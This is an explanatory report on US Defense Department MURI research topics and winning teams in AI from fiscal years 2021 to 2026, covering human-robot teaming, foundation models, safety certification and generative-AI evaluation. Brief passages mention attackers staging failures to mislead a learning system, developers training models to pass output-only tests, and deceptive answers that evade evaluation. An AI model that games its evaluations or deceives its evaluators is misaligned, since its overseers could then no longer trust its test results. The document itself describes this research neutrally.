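- **Robust learning.** The Army wanted learning methods with guarantees of correctness, even against an attacker who looks for situations that the training missed.
- **Anti-fragility.** A robust system withstands a failure, while an anti-fragile one learns from it and becomes stronger. The Army's example was financial markets that survive rare, severe shocks.
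- **Team science.** People and programs fail in different ways, so a good team would use each to cover for the other. The Army thought that this required a shared mental model, meaning a common understanding of who does what and what each member can do.

Anti-fragility is the riskiest of these ideas in security. Each lesson may require a successful break-in, and an attacker who knows that a system learns from its failures could stage failures to teach it the wrong thing. The Army did ask for models of attackers who use deception.

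Jha's team focused on how humans and bots work together in teams. Tkacik (2021), in *CyLab researchers awarded MURI grant to study human-bot teams*, quotes its proposal: "little is known about how to manage, observe, and improve hybrid teams". Organizations already used such teams against cyberattacks, so the researchers were trying to explain existing teams as well as design new ones. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Building better human bot cybersecurity teams* lists psychologists, decision scientists, and experts in security and machine learning among the team's members.

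Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne leads the Australian part, which the Australian government pays for. According to Defence Connect's *Applications open for AUSMURI 2020 program*, Australia's defense department picked this topic from the American list to fund itself.

Koushanfar's team started with a scenario in which large numbers of bots battle one another. UC San Diego's *AutoComBOT* describes how the bots may lose contact with any reliable central controller and still have to act together quickly. The team therefore wanted to build safety and self-monitoring into each bot. It also planned to study deception, recovery from attack, and games between people and AI. The project included a team science task, which UC Santa Barbara (2021) assigned to Young Ji Kim, one of its researchers.

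The two projects overlap in subject, and UC San Diego leads one and is a partner in the other. They differ greatly in funding, since Jha's team could receive $6.25 million over five years at the Army's usual rate, while the extra teams averaged $2.5 million each. The universities' statements about both projects describe plans, not findings.

### Fiscal year 2022: learning more like people do

The FY2022 table is less complete than the tables for other years because it is based on the funding notice and university announcements rather than the official list of selected projects. The notice (Department of Defense, 2021) lists two core AI topics and three borderline ones. The table is missing winners for three of these five topics, any of which may have ended without an award.

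| Project | Topic | Office | Lead university and PI | Partners | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of human-robot teaming (official title not given) | 24. Systems-Level Foundations for Agile, Dynamic, and Ad Hoc Human Autonomy Teams | ONR | UC San Diego, Laurel Riek | Penn State, Princeton, UC Santa Barbara, Michigan State, Notre Dame, US Military Academy | Core |
| Not identified | 20. Self-learning for Real-world Perception | ONR | Not identified | Not identified | Core |
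| Learning to mine a soundscape | 18. Learning from Hearing | ONR | Johns Hopkins University, Mounya Elhilali | Maryland, Carnegie Mellon | Borderline |
| Not identified | 5. Understanding Neural Systems Integration for Competent Autonomy in Decision and Control | AFOSR | Not identified | Not identified | Borderline |
| Not identified | 1. Social Network-Transcendent Behavioral Dynamics | AFOSR | Not identified | Not identified | Borderline |

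The topic on self-learning was the most ambitious. The Navy thought AI systems needed too many examples and sometimes drew absurd conclusions because they knew too little about the world. It wanted agents that learn mostly by watching and trying things, with an occasional demonstration or explanation from a person. They would combine statistical learning with logic and analogy, an approach close to neurosymbolic AI. The Navy also saw promise in causal and counterfactual reasoning, which deals with what makes things happen and what would have happened under different circumstances.

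Such an agent chooses much of its own experience, so its designers cannot check in advance everything it will learn. The Navy asked for ways to keep it from learning concepts that lead to harmful decisions without restricting its exploration too much. The Navy also wanted the agent to notice when it lacked key information and ask a person for help.

Elhilali's project is about how people, animals and models use sound to work out what is around them. According to the University of Maryland's *Maryland Engineering Collaborates on Three MURIs*, the team wants to learn what internal representations each forms and how these guide behavior. The Navy was mainly interested in undersea settings and suggested comparing mammals such as bats and dolphins, which use sound where they cannot see. This is borderline as an AI topic because most of the research it called for was on animals, although the Navy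 hoped to use the findings in computer models. The Air Force's topic on neural systems is borderline for the same reason.

### What makes people and machines a team

Riek's project fits topic 24 in subject and sponsor, although the university's announcement does not name the topic. According to the Navy, researchers did not agree on what a human-autonomy team was or when one was worth having. Most had studied small groups doing short, structured tasks. They had paid little attention to how team members learn to work together over months, or to how people with little training cooperate with an unfamiliar machine when they must do so immediately.

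The Navy's working definition of a team is a group with a common goal that it believes it can reach in a limited time. Its members have specialized roles and depend on one another. It also matters who the members are, because two of them can develop a relationship that a replacement would not have. By this definition, a person operating a drone by remote control is probably not in a team with it, since the drone does not rely on the person as a teammate would.

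The Navy allowed team members to understand the goal differently. This is looser than the shared mental model in the Army's FY2021 topic, and probably more realistic for a robot working beside a surgeon. Because members who differ in this way need to know when to speak up, the Navy wanted a general theory of when teammates should communicate and how they can recover when communication breaks down.

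The Navy also doubted that machines should imitate human teammates. People and machines differ so much that the best arrangement might be a new kind of organization, and the Navy wanted to know when a team was the wrong choice.

*UC San Diego Researchers Win Big in 2022 Department of Defense* (Shultz, 2022) describes the winning project on computational models of human-robot teaming in complex, uncertain environments. The team draws on robotics, AI and the study of how groups think together. Riek wants robots to recognize a group's goals, activities and intentions. Riek had already developed machine-learning methods that track a clinical team and recognize the people in it.

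Riek's intended settings, emergency medicine and disaster response, suit the topic well because the people involved may never have met, the situation changes quickly, and nobody has time to explain things to a robot. They are also hard places to experiment, because a robot that misjudges what a medical team is doing could delay treatment. Tracking people is only a first step toward understanding their intentions. A robot can see that a nurse is reaching for a tray, but the reason may depend on something a doctor said a minute earlier.

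### Fiscal year 2023: one core topic

The Department expected to spend about $190 million on FY2023 awards but announced $220 million. Seven of the 24 topics had two winning teams each. Those seven covered subjects including climate risk, quantum physics and human attention, but none was an AI topic.

| Project | Topic | Office | Lead university and PI | Partners | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
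| A Framework for Universal Generalization via Memory Based Computation | 2. Neuro-Inspired Distributed Deep Learning | ARO | MIT, Pulkit Agrawal | UC Berkeley, Harvard | Core |
| OptNet: Optimization with p-bit Networks | 8. Supremacy over Quantum: Efficient Real-World Optimization on Stochastic Binary Networks | ONR | Purdue University, Supriyo Datta | UC Santa Barbara, UC Berkeley, Cornell | Borderline |
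| Data-Driven Closure Models and Constitutive Relations | 10. Deep learning and mixed-precision algorithms for multiphysics and optimization models (title shortened) | ONR | Caltech, Kaushik Bhattacharya | Harvard | Borderline |
| Cognitive Security and its Mitigation | 20. Cognitive Security | AFOSR | University of Colorado Boulder, Leanne Hirshfield | US Air Force Academy, Texas A&M | Borderline |

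In the title of Agrawal's project, "generalization" means doing well on cases unlike those in the training data. The Navy wanted to use self-learning agents to overcome poor performance on such cases. The title suggests that Agrawal's team looked to memory for a solution, as the Army had two years earlier in its topic on neurons and glia.

Datta's project is about computing hardware. A p-bit, or probabilistic bit, flips at random between 0 and 1, and its inputs make one value more likely. A network of p-bits can search for good solutions to problems with a vast number of possible combinations, such as scheduling. The topic's title shows that the Navy hopes such networks could outperform quantum computers at this work. The same hardware can run some machine-learning models, but the topic is optimization.

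Bhattacharya's team uses data to improve physical simulations. A simulation of a large object cannot follow every small-scale process inside it, so researchers replace the fine detail with an approximate formula called a closure model. A constitutive relation is a similar formula for how a material responds to forces or heat. Deep learning can help find both kinds of formula, so it is a tool for physics here, as in Karniadakis's FY2020 project.

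Cognitive security means protecting people's judgment from manipulation. Hirshfield's team planned to develop a theory of it, measure people's brain and body responses, and build interactive deep learning models. Carley's FY2021 project had a similar subject, and in FY2024 the Department funded another project in the area, on belief and AI narratives.

None of the 24 topic titles mentions language models. White papers for FY2023 were due on 16 May 2022 (Department of Defense, 2022), six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

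## Which AI topics were announced for fiscal years 2024 to 2026, and who won them?

The three research offices set at least 73 MURI topics for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. Nine were core AI topics: two in FY2024, two in FY2025 and five in FY2026. Another seven were borderline. Only the FY2024 winners are on a public list. For FY2025 and FY2026, one university has announced a team that seems to fit an AI topic.

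| Fiscal year | Topics | Planned funding | Teams | Announced total | Average per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 with winners | not available | 30 | $221 million | $7.5 million |
| 2025 | 26 | about $200 million | not available | not available | not available |
| 2026 | 22 | about $170 million | 20 | $150 million | $7.5 million |

The Department of Defense (2024) reported the FY2024 totals and counted 73 universities and other academic institutions on the winning teams. The Department seems to have rounded its average up, since $221 million divided by 30 is about $7.4 million. The FY2026 award figures come from the official release that Newsroom America published.

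The planned sums for FY2025 and FY2026 would each have paid for about one full-size grant per topic. In FY2026 the Department announced $20 million less than planned.

### Fiscal year 2024: two teams for each core topic

The Department of Defense list of FY2024 winners has two teams for each of five topics. The Navy sponsored all five, including both core AI topics. In FY2023, none of the topics with two winners concerned AI.

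| Project | Topic | Office | Lead university and PI | Partners | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, Learning, and Game Theory | 5. Theory and Algorithms for Learning and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems | ONR | Columbia University, Christos Papadimitriou | MIT, Maryland, Carnegie Mellon, UC San Diego | Core |
| New Game Theory for New Agents | 5, as above | ONR | University of Michigan, Vijay Subramanian | Yale, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, Southern California, MIT, Harvard, Caltech, Cornell | Core |
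| REPRISM | 9. Cognitive and Neuroscience-Inspired Problem-Solving for Autonomous Systems in Physical Environments | ONR | Brown University, George Konidaris | MIT | Core |
| Overcoming Unexpected Failures using Neurocognitive Multi-abstraction Active Exploration | 9, as above | ONR | Carnegie Mellon University, David Held | UMass Amherst, MIT, Princeton, Stanford, Washington | Core |
| Evaluating, Predicting, Optimizing, and Monitoring Hypothetical Interventions in Large Networked Systems | 1. Interventions in Large and Complex Networks | ONR | MIT, Caroline Uhler | Harvard, Princeton, Stanford | Borderline |
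| METHODS | 3. Machine Learning Methods for Phase Change Heat Transfer Modeling and Design | ONR | Purdue University, Justin Weibel | Georgia Tech, Case Western Reserve, Brown, Michigan State | Borderline |
| Fundamentals of Machine Learning for Phase Change Heat Transfer | 3, as above | ONR | UC Irvine, Yoonjin Won | Stanford, Illinois, MIT | Borderline |
| Mathematics of Digital Twins | 11. A New Mathematical Paradigm for Integrating Data, Models, Decisions | AFOSR | Stanford University, Daniel Tartakovsky | Ohio State, UC San Diego, Caltech | Borderline |
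| BRAIN (Belief Resonance and AI Narratives) | 16. Modeling and Measuring Multilevel Resonance | AFOSR | Indiana University, Yong-Yeol Ahn | New York University, UC Berkeley | Borderline |

MIT is a partner in all four core teams. It also leads one of the borderline projects and is a partner in another.

The topic on multi-agent systems deals with a problem that a program learning alone does not have. When several programs learn at once, each one's progress changes the problem for the others. Game theorists often describe a stable outcome as a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. For every agent:

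payoff(own strategy, others' strategies) ≥ payoff(any alternative, others' strategies)

Learning agents do not always reach such an outcome. In rock-paper-scissors, two programs that each keep adjusting to beat the other's last move can cycle through the three moves without settling. The Michigan team's full title includes "mixed-agents", which probably means groups that combine people and programs.

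The other core topic covers robots that meet an unexpected problem. Konidaris's title suggests a robot that solves problems by changing how it represents them. For example, a robot that represents a chair only as an obstacle will not stand on it to reach a shelf. Held's team emphasizes exploration after a failure. If a door does not open, the robot could try the handle another way or look for another route. These decisions are at different levels of detail, which is probably what "multi-abstraction" means.

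Uhler's project is borderline because its central question is causal, although researchers often use machine learning to answer such questions. Knowing that two things occur together is different from knowing what happens when someone changes one of them:

P(Y | X = x) is not generally equal to P(Y | do(X = x))

The left side is the probability of Y where X happens to equal x, and the right side is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. Towns with more firefighters may have more fires, but hiring firefighters does not cause fires. Cause and effect are harder to determine in a large network, because a change at one point can spread to many others.

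Ahn's team studies how stories and beliefs reinforce each other now that generative AI can produce stories easily. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular object, such as one aircraft engine, that engineers keep updating with data from that object. The two heat-transfer teams use machine learning to model processes such as boiling.

The count leaves out Yale's project on oscillators because its topic does not concern AI. For the same reason, it leaves out an Army project, led by Francesco Bullo of UC Santa Barbara, that extends from synchronized oscillations to neural computing.

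### Fiscal year 2025: foundation models and safety

No FY2024 topic title mentions large AI models, though Ahn's project title mentions generative AI. The Navy made large AI models a topic for FY2025. The Office of Naval Research listed it in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, a notice published on 23 February 2024, before the Department had announced the FY2024 winners.

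| Topic | Office | Class | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18. Conceptual and Computational Methods for Exploiting Foundation Models for Perception | ONR | Core | Not identified |
| 26. Safety of Intelligent Autonomous Systems under Dynamic Conditions | ONR | Core | Probably University of Texas at Austin, Ufuk Topcu |
| 9. Quantum Machine Learning Foundations for Quantum Data Processing | ARO | Borderline | Not identified |
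| 11. Large-scale Bi-directional Control for Hybrid Adaptive Networks | ARO | Borderline | Not identified |

The Department offered up to $1.5 million extra on each of six topics for teams that included historically Black colleges or other minority-serving institutions. None of the six was an AI topic.

Foundation models are large models trained on huge and varied collections of data, such as text or images. The Navy hoped that their general knowledge could help a robot understand what it sees. Perception is an inverse problem: the robot has the sensor data and must work back to the scene that produced them. Many scenes could produce the same data. A small car nearby and a large one far away, for instance, can look identical in a photograph. One standard remedy is to choose the scene x that minimizes

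mismatch between x and the sensor data + λ × implausibility of x

This has the same form as the combined error in a physics-informed neural network, with general knowledge of the world in place of a physical equation. Researchers had long lacked a large and detailed enough source of such knowledge. A foundation model might be one, but the Navy did not know how to turn the knowledge spread across its billions of parameters into a usable constraint.

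Relying on it is also risky, because foundation models give wrong answers about things that were too rare in their training data, and their answers are sometimes inconsistent. If λ is large, a mistaken estimate of what is plausible can outweigh correct sensor data, and the robot will miss the unusual event it most needs to detect. The Office of Naval Research therefore asked for ways to detect and correct false information and inconsistencies, and for mathematical methods to predict how well a perception system would perform, especially in rare cases that ordinary tests miss. It expected these methods to reduce the need for testing but not eliminate it.

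The Navy was most interested in machines that could infer activities and causes, because object recognition was already much more advanced. It also asked how far researchers could shrink the models to fit small mobile machines, and how much this would reduce performance.

Both Army topics are borderline. The one on quantum machine learning is mainly about quantum sensors. Converting ordinary data into quantum form may take so long that it cancels any gain in speed, but a quantum sensor's data are already in that form. The other topic is about connecting artificial neural networks to networks of more than ten thousand living brain cells grown in a laboratory. Living networks adapt better and use less energy, while artificial ones handle more data, and the Army wanted a common "language" between them. Much of the work would be cell biology, though a reader could reasonably call this topic core.

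### A safety certificate that keeps changing

*Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy 2026) describes a MURI project led by Topcu, who also led the FY2018 project on learning for control. The University of Texas at Austin announcement does not give the fiscal year, topic, sponsor or amount. The project likely falls under the FY2025 topic on safety under dynamic conditions, but this is unconfirmed. Its subject closely matches that topic, and none of the FY2026 topics fits as well. Two of the planned test cases, shipboard firefighting and underwater mine countermeasures, also suggest Navy sponsorship.

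The other five researchers are Elias Bareinboim of Columbia, Matthew Bolton of Virginia, Cody Fleming of Iowa State, Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts.

Regulators traditionally certify a machine once, against a fixed set of assumptions. An autonomous system's certificate can become outdated as its software learns, its surroundings change, and people revise their ideas of acceptable risk. Topcu's team wants certification to continue as long as the system is in use. According to Levy, the team compares this with clinical trials, in which doctors first test a treatment on a limited group and widen its use as evidence accumulates. A firefighting robot might first work in an empty compartment, then in one with known obstacles, and only later beside a crew.

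The comparison with drug trials is useful but incomplete, because a drug normally stays the same throughout its trials, while a robot that learns may behave differently by the next stage, and the earlier evidence may no longer apply. To address this, the team plans to study how safety guarantees weaken outside tested conditions and develop checks that work alongside learning while keeping a measurable safety margin. It also plans to record what designers, operators and users each expect, and how their expectations change.

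### Fiscal year 2026: five core topics

| Topic | Office | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Ethical Constructs and Adaptive Learning Systems | AFOSR | Core |
| 10. Ontology Engineering for Machine Learning in Open-ended Sensor, Model, User Systems | ARO | Core |
| 14. Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI | ONR | Core |
| 15. Brain-inspired Large Neural Models for Intelligent Robots | ONR | Core |
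| 21. Continuous Improvement and Assessment to Achieve Autonomous Skilled Performance | ONR | Core |
| 13. Optimized Photonic Inference Systems | ARO | Borderline |

The borderline topic covers tiny optical structures that shape light before it reaches a sensor. These structures, combined with a processor, can help with tasks such as classifying images, but most of the research is in optics.

The winners of these topics are unidentified. The Department announced the awards only in late October 2026, so some universities may not have publicized theirs yet. The newest MURI items on the Department's basic research website date from March 2024, so it doesn't cover the FY2025 or FY2026 awards. Some of the AI topics may have had no winner.

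### Testing generative AI

The Navy's Topic 14 starts from the unreliability of models such as ChatGPT, which can produce both astonishing and embarrassing answers. The Navy worried most about invented answers that look correct and even seem to be supported by scientific papers.

Engineers can test an ordinary classifier by comparing its outputs with known answers:

accuracy = number of correct outputs / number of test inputs

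This works poorly for generative AI. Many requests, such as one for a plan or a summary, have no single correct answer. The model also chooses partly at random among possible outputs, so it may answer a question well once and badly the next time. Developers therefore depend heavily on people's ratings, which are subjective, and only a handful of companies can afford enough raters.

The Navy wanted methods that could evaluate any trained model quickly and then keep monitoring it for deterioration or tampering. The Department of Defense notice tentatively defines five properties to test. The last column gives example checks that did not come from the Navy.

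| Property | Meaning | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Answers are accurate, where a correct answer exists | Ask for facts that an evaluator can look up |
| Robustness | Answers stay consistent when the prompt varies | Ask the same question in ten ways |
| Trustworthiness | Answers do not mislead, which could indicate hidden bias or tampering | Check whether the sources the model cites support its answer |
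| Expertise | The model can offer a wide scope of solutions | Set problems from many fields |
| Helpfulness | The model can offer steps toward a solution it cannot reach at first | Set a problem that is too hard and judge the partial answer |

A model can have one property without another. For example, a model that gives the same wrong date however a user words the question is robust but unreliable. Trustworthiness is probably the hardest property to test, because a skillfully deceptive answer is hard to distinguish from a good one.

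The proposed battery of tests comes from an analogy with medicine, where doctors can detect many brain disorders without fully understanding the brain. The Navy asked whether tests could similarly show that a model has a "disorder", such as a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers might look inside the network for patterns of activity that accompany hallucinations or evasive answers.

Doctors can compare a patient with many healthy people, but nobody has agreed on what a healthy model looks like. Tests of internal activity also require access to the model itself, which outsiders usually lack when a company offers only a chat service. Tests of the outputs alone don't need this access, but a developer could train a model to pass them.

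The Navy also asked how much of the evaluation to leave to AI. It said that human standards may hold back useful solutions that people cannot understand, but that letting models evaluate and monitor themselves might result in "an AI Frankenstein". Teams could study which evaluations to hand over to AI, what properties an AI evaluator should have, and how to train and monitor it, though people would still have to judge whether the evaluator is good.

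Another suggestion was to recruit many thousands of human evaluators and combine their views using social choice theory, the study of group decisions. That is harder than taking a vote. Suppose that three evaluators rank answers A, B and C as follows:

- first evaluator: A, B, C
- second evaluator: B, C, A
- third evaluator: C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority has no favorite. Which answer wins then depends on the method of combining the rankings.

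A university team with $7.5 million could not match the largest companies' spending on human raters. Its best chance of producing something useful is to develop a cheap test that predicts the results of expensive human evaluation.

### Ethics for machines that keep learning

The Air Force's Topic 2 is about machines that adapt as they work in teams with people. The Air Force wanted research on how a machine could represent ethical principles, interpret them in a particular situation and act on them quickly, using a computer small enough to carry on board. It excluded the familiar questions of bias, fairness and transparency, although the suggested research includes work toward explainability, which overlaps with transparency.

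Engineers can already bind machines to some limits. One method among the notice's references uses a control barrier function, h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller may take only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number. If h is a drone's distance from a wall, the drone may approach quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer. At the wall h is zero, so it cannot fall any further.

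An ethical limit is much harder to write this way. For example, judging whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians depends on the whole situation, and there is no agreed way to measure how far an attack is from the limit. The Air Force expected traditional control methods to work only in trivial cases, and it doubted that the military could run enough experiments for a machine to learn ethics from data. The topic covers human-machine teams in general, but its references include a 2009 report on an "ethical governor" to constrain lethal action by autonomous systems.

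Human ethics may not transfer directly to machines either. The Department of Defense cites evidence that people judge the same kinds of behavior differently in humans and robots. The Air Force therefore wanted researchers to consider how people and machines interpret each other's conduct, as well as conduct among people and among machines.

The Air Force's goals are in tension, because it questioned whether ethical concepts suit numerical measures of risk but also wanted metrics for refining and optimizing a machine's ethical behavior. A machine that optimizes a poor metric could score well while acting badly. The Air Force also accepted that a team might not fully validate its approach during the grant, so five years of work could produce a promising theory that nobody has fully tested.

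### Shared concepts, robot brains and practical skill

The Army's Topic 10 concerns devices that learn together but sense different things. In ordinary federated learning, a central computer sends a model to many devices, each device adjusts it using local data, and the central computer combines the results. A common way to combine them is a weighted average:

new w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is device k's version of the model's weights, nₖ is the number of examples that device used, and n is the total number of examples. This method requires devices with matching models and works best when their data are similar. It cannot directly combine a camera's model of a truck with a microphone's.

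The Army wanted the devices to share an ontology, an organized set of concepts and the relations between them. Both devices could then report a truck moving north, even though one detected it by sight and the other by sound. The system would also have to accept new kinds of data. The Army asked for ways to balance competing goals, since a compact message saves bandwidth but may leave out something important.

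Topic 15 is again about large models for robots, under the same three Navy officials as the FY2025 topic on perception. The Navy wanted robots that can assemble and take apart objects by sight and touch, work out why a step failed, and change the plan. Current models need enormous amounts of data and energy and struggle with long tasks. The Navy suggested borrowing ideas from the brain, including the waves of activity that travel across its outer layer. According to the Department of Defense, artificial networks with such waves learn 100 times faster and can memorize inputs for 100 times longer. The notice gives no task or comparison for these figures, so they justify studying the idea but don't predict how well it would work in robots.

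Topic 21 is about skills that people cannot fully explain. A beginner follows explicit steps, but an expert responds to cues without conscious thought and often cannot say which ones mattered. Programmers who rely on experts' explanations therefore miss much of the skill. The Navy had already discussed this shift from conscious to automatic skill in its FY2018 topic on self-assessment.

The Navy proposed recording the surroundings in detail while measuring when a person's brain reacts to something surprising. Machine learning could then pick out the likely cues. Researchers could alter those cues in virtual reality to see whether performance changes, which would help show whether a cue caused a good decision or merely accompanied it.

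The Navy's practical examples included repairing structures when a part is missing, driving aggressively over difficult ground, and loading awkward cargo. The Navy noted that robots still had great difficulty building complex models from construction toys for children aged seven to twelve, even on a tabletop in ideal conditions.

### The next competition

No FY2027 MURI notice seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The FY2025 and FY2026 notices came out in February 2024 and March 2025, so the next would have been due in early 2026 on the same schedule. The three offices have continued at least one related program. The Office of Naval Research notice for FY2027 research equipment had a deadline of 6 November 2026. The MURI competition may be late, or the Department may have changed its schedule.
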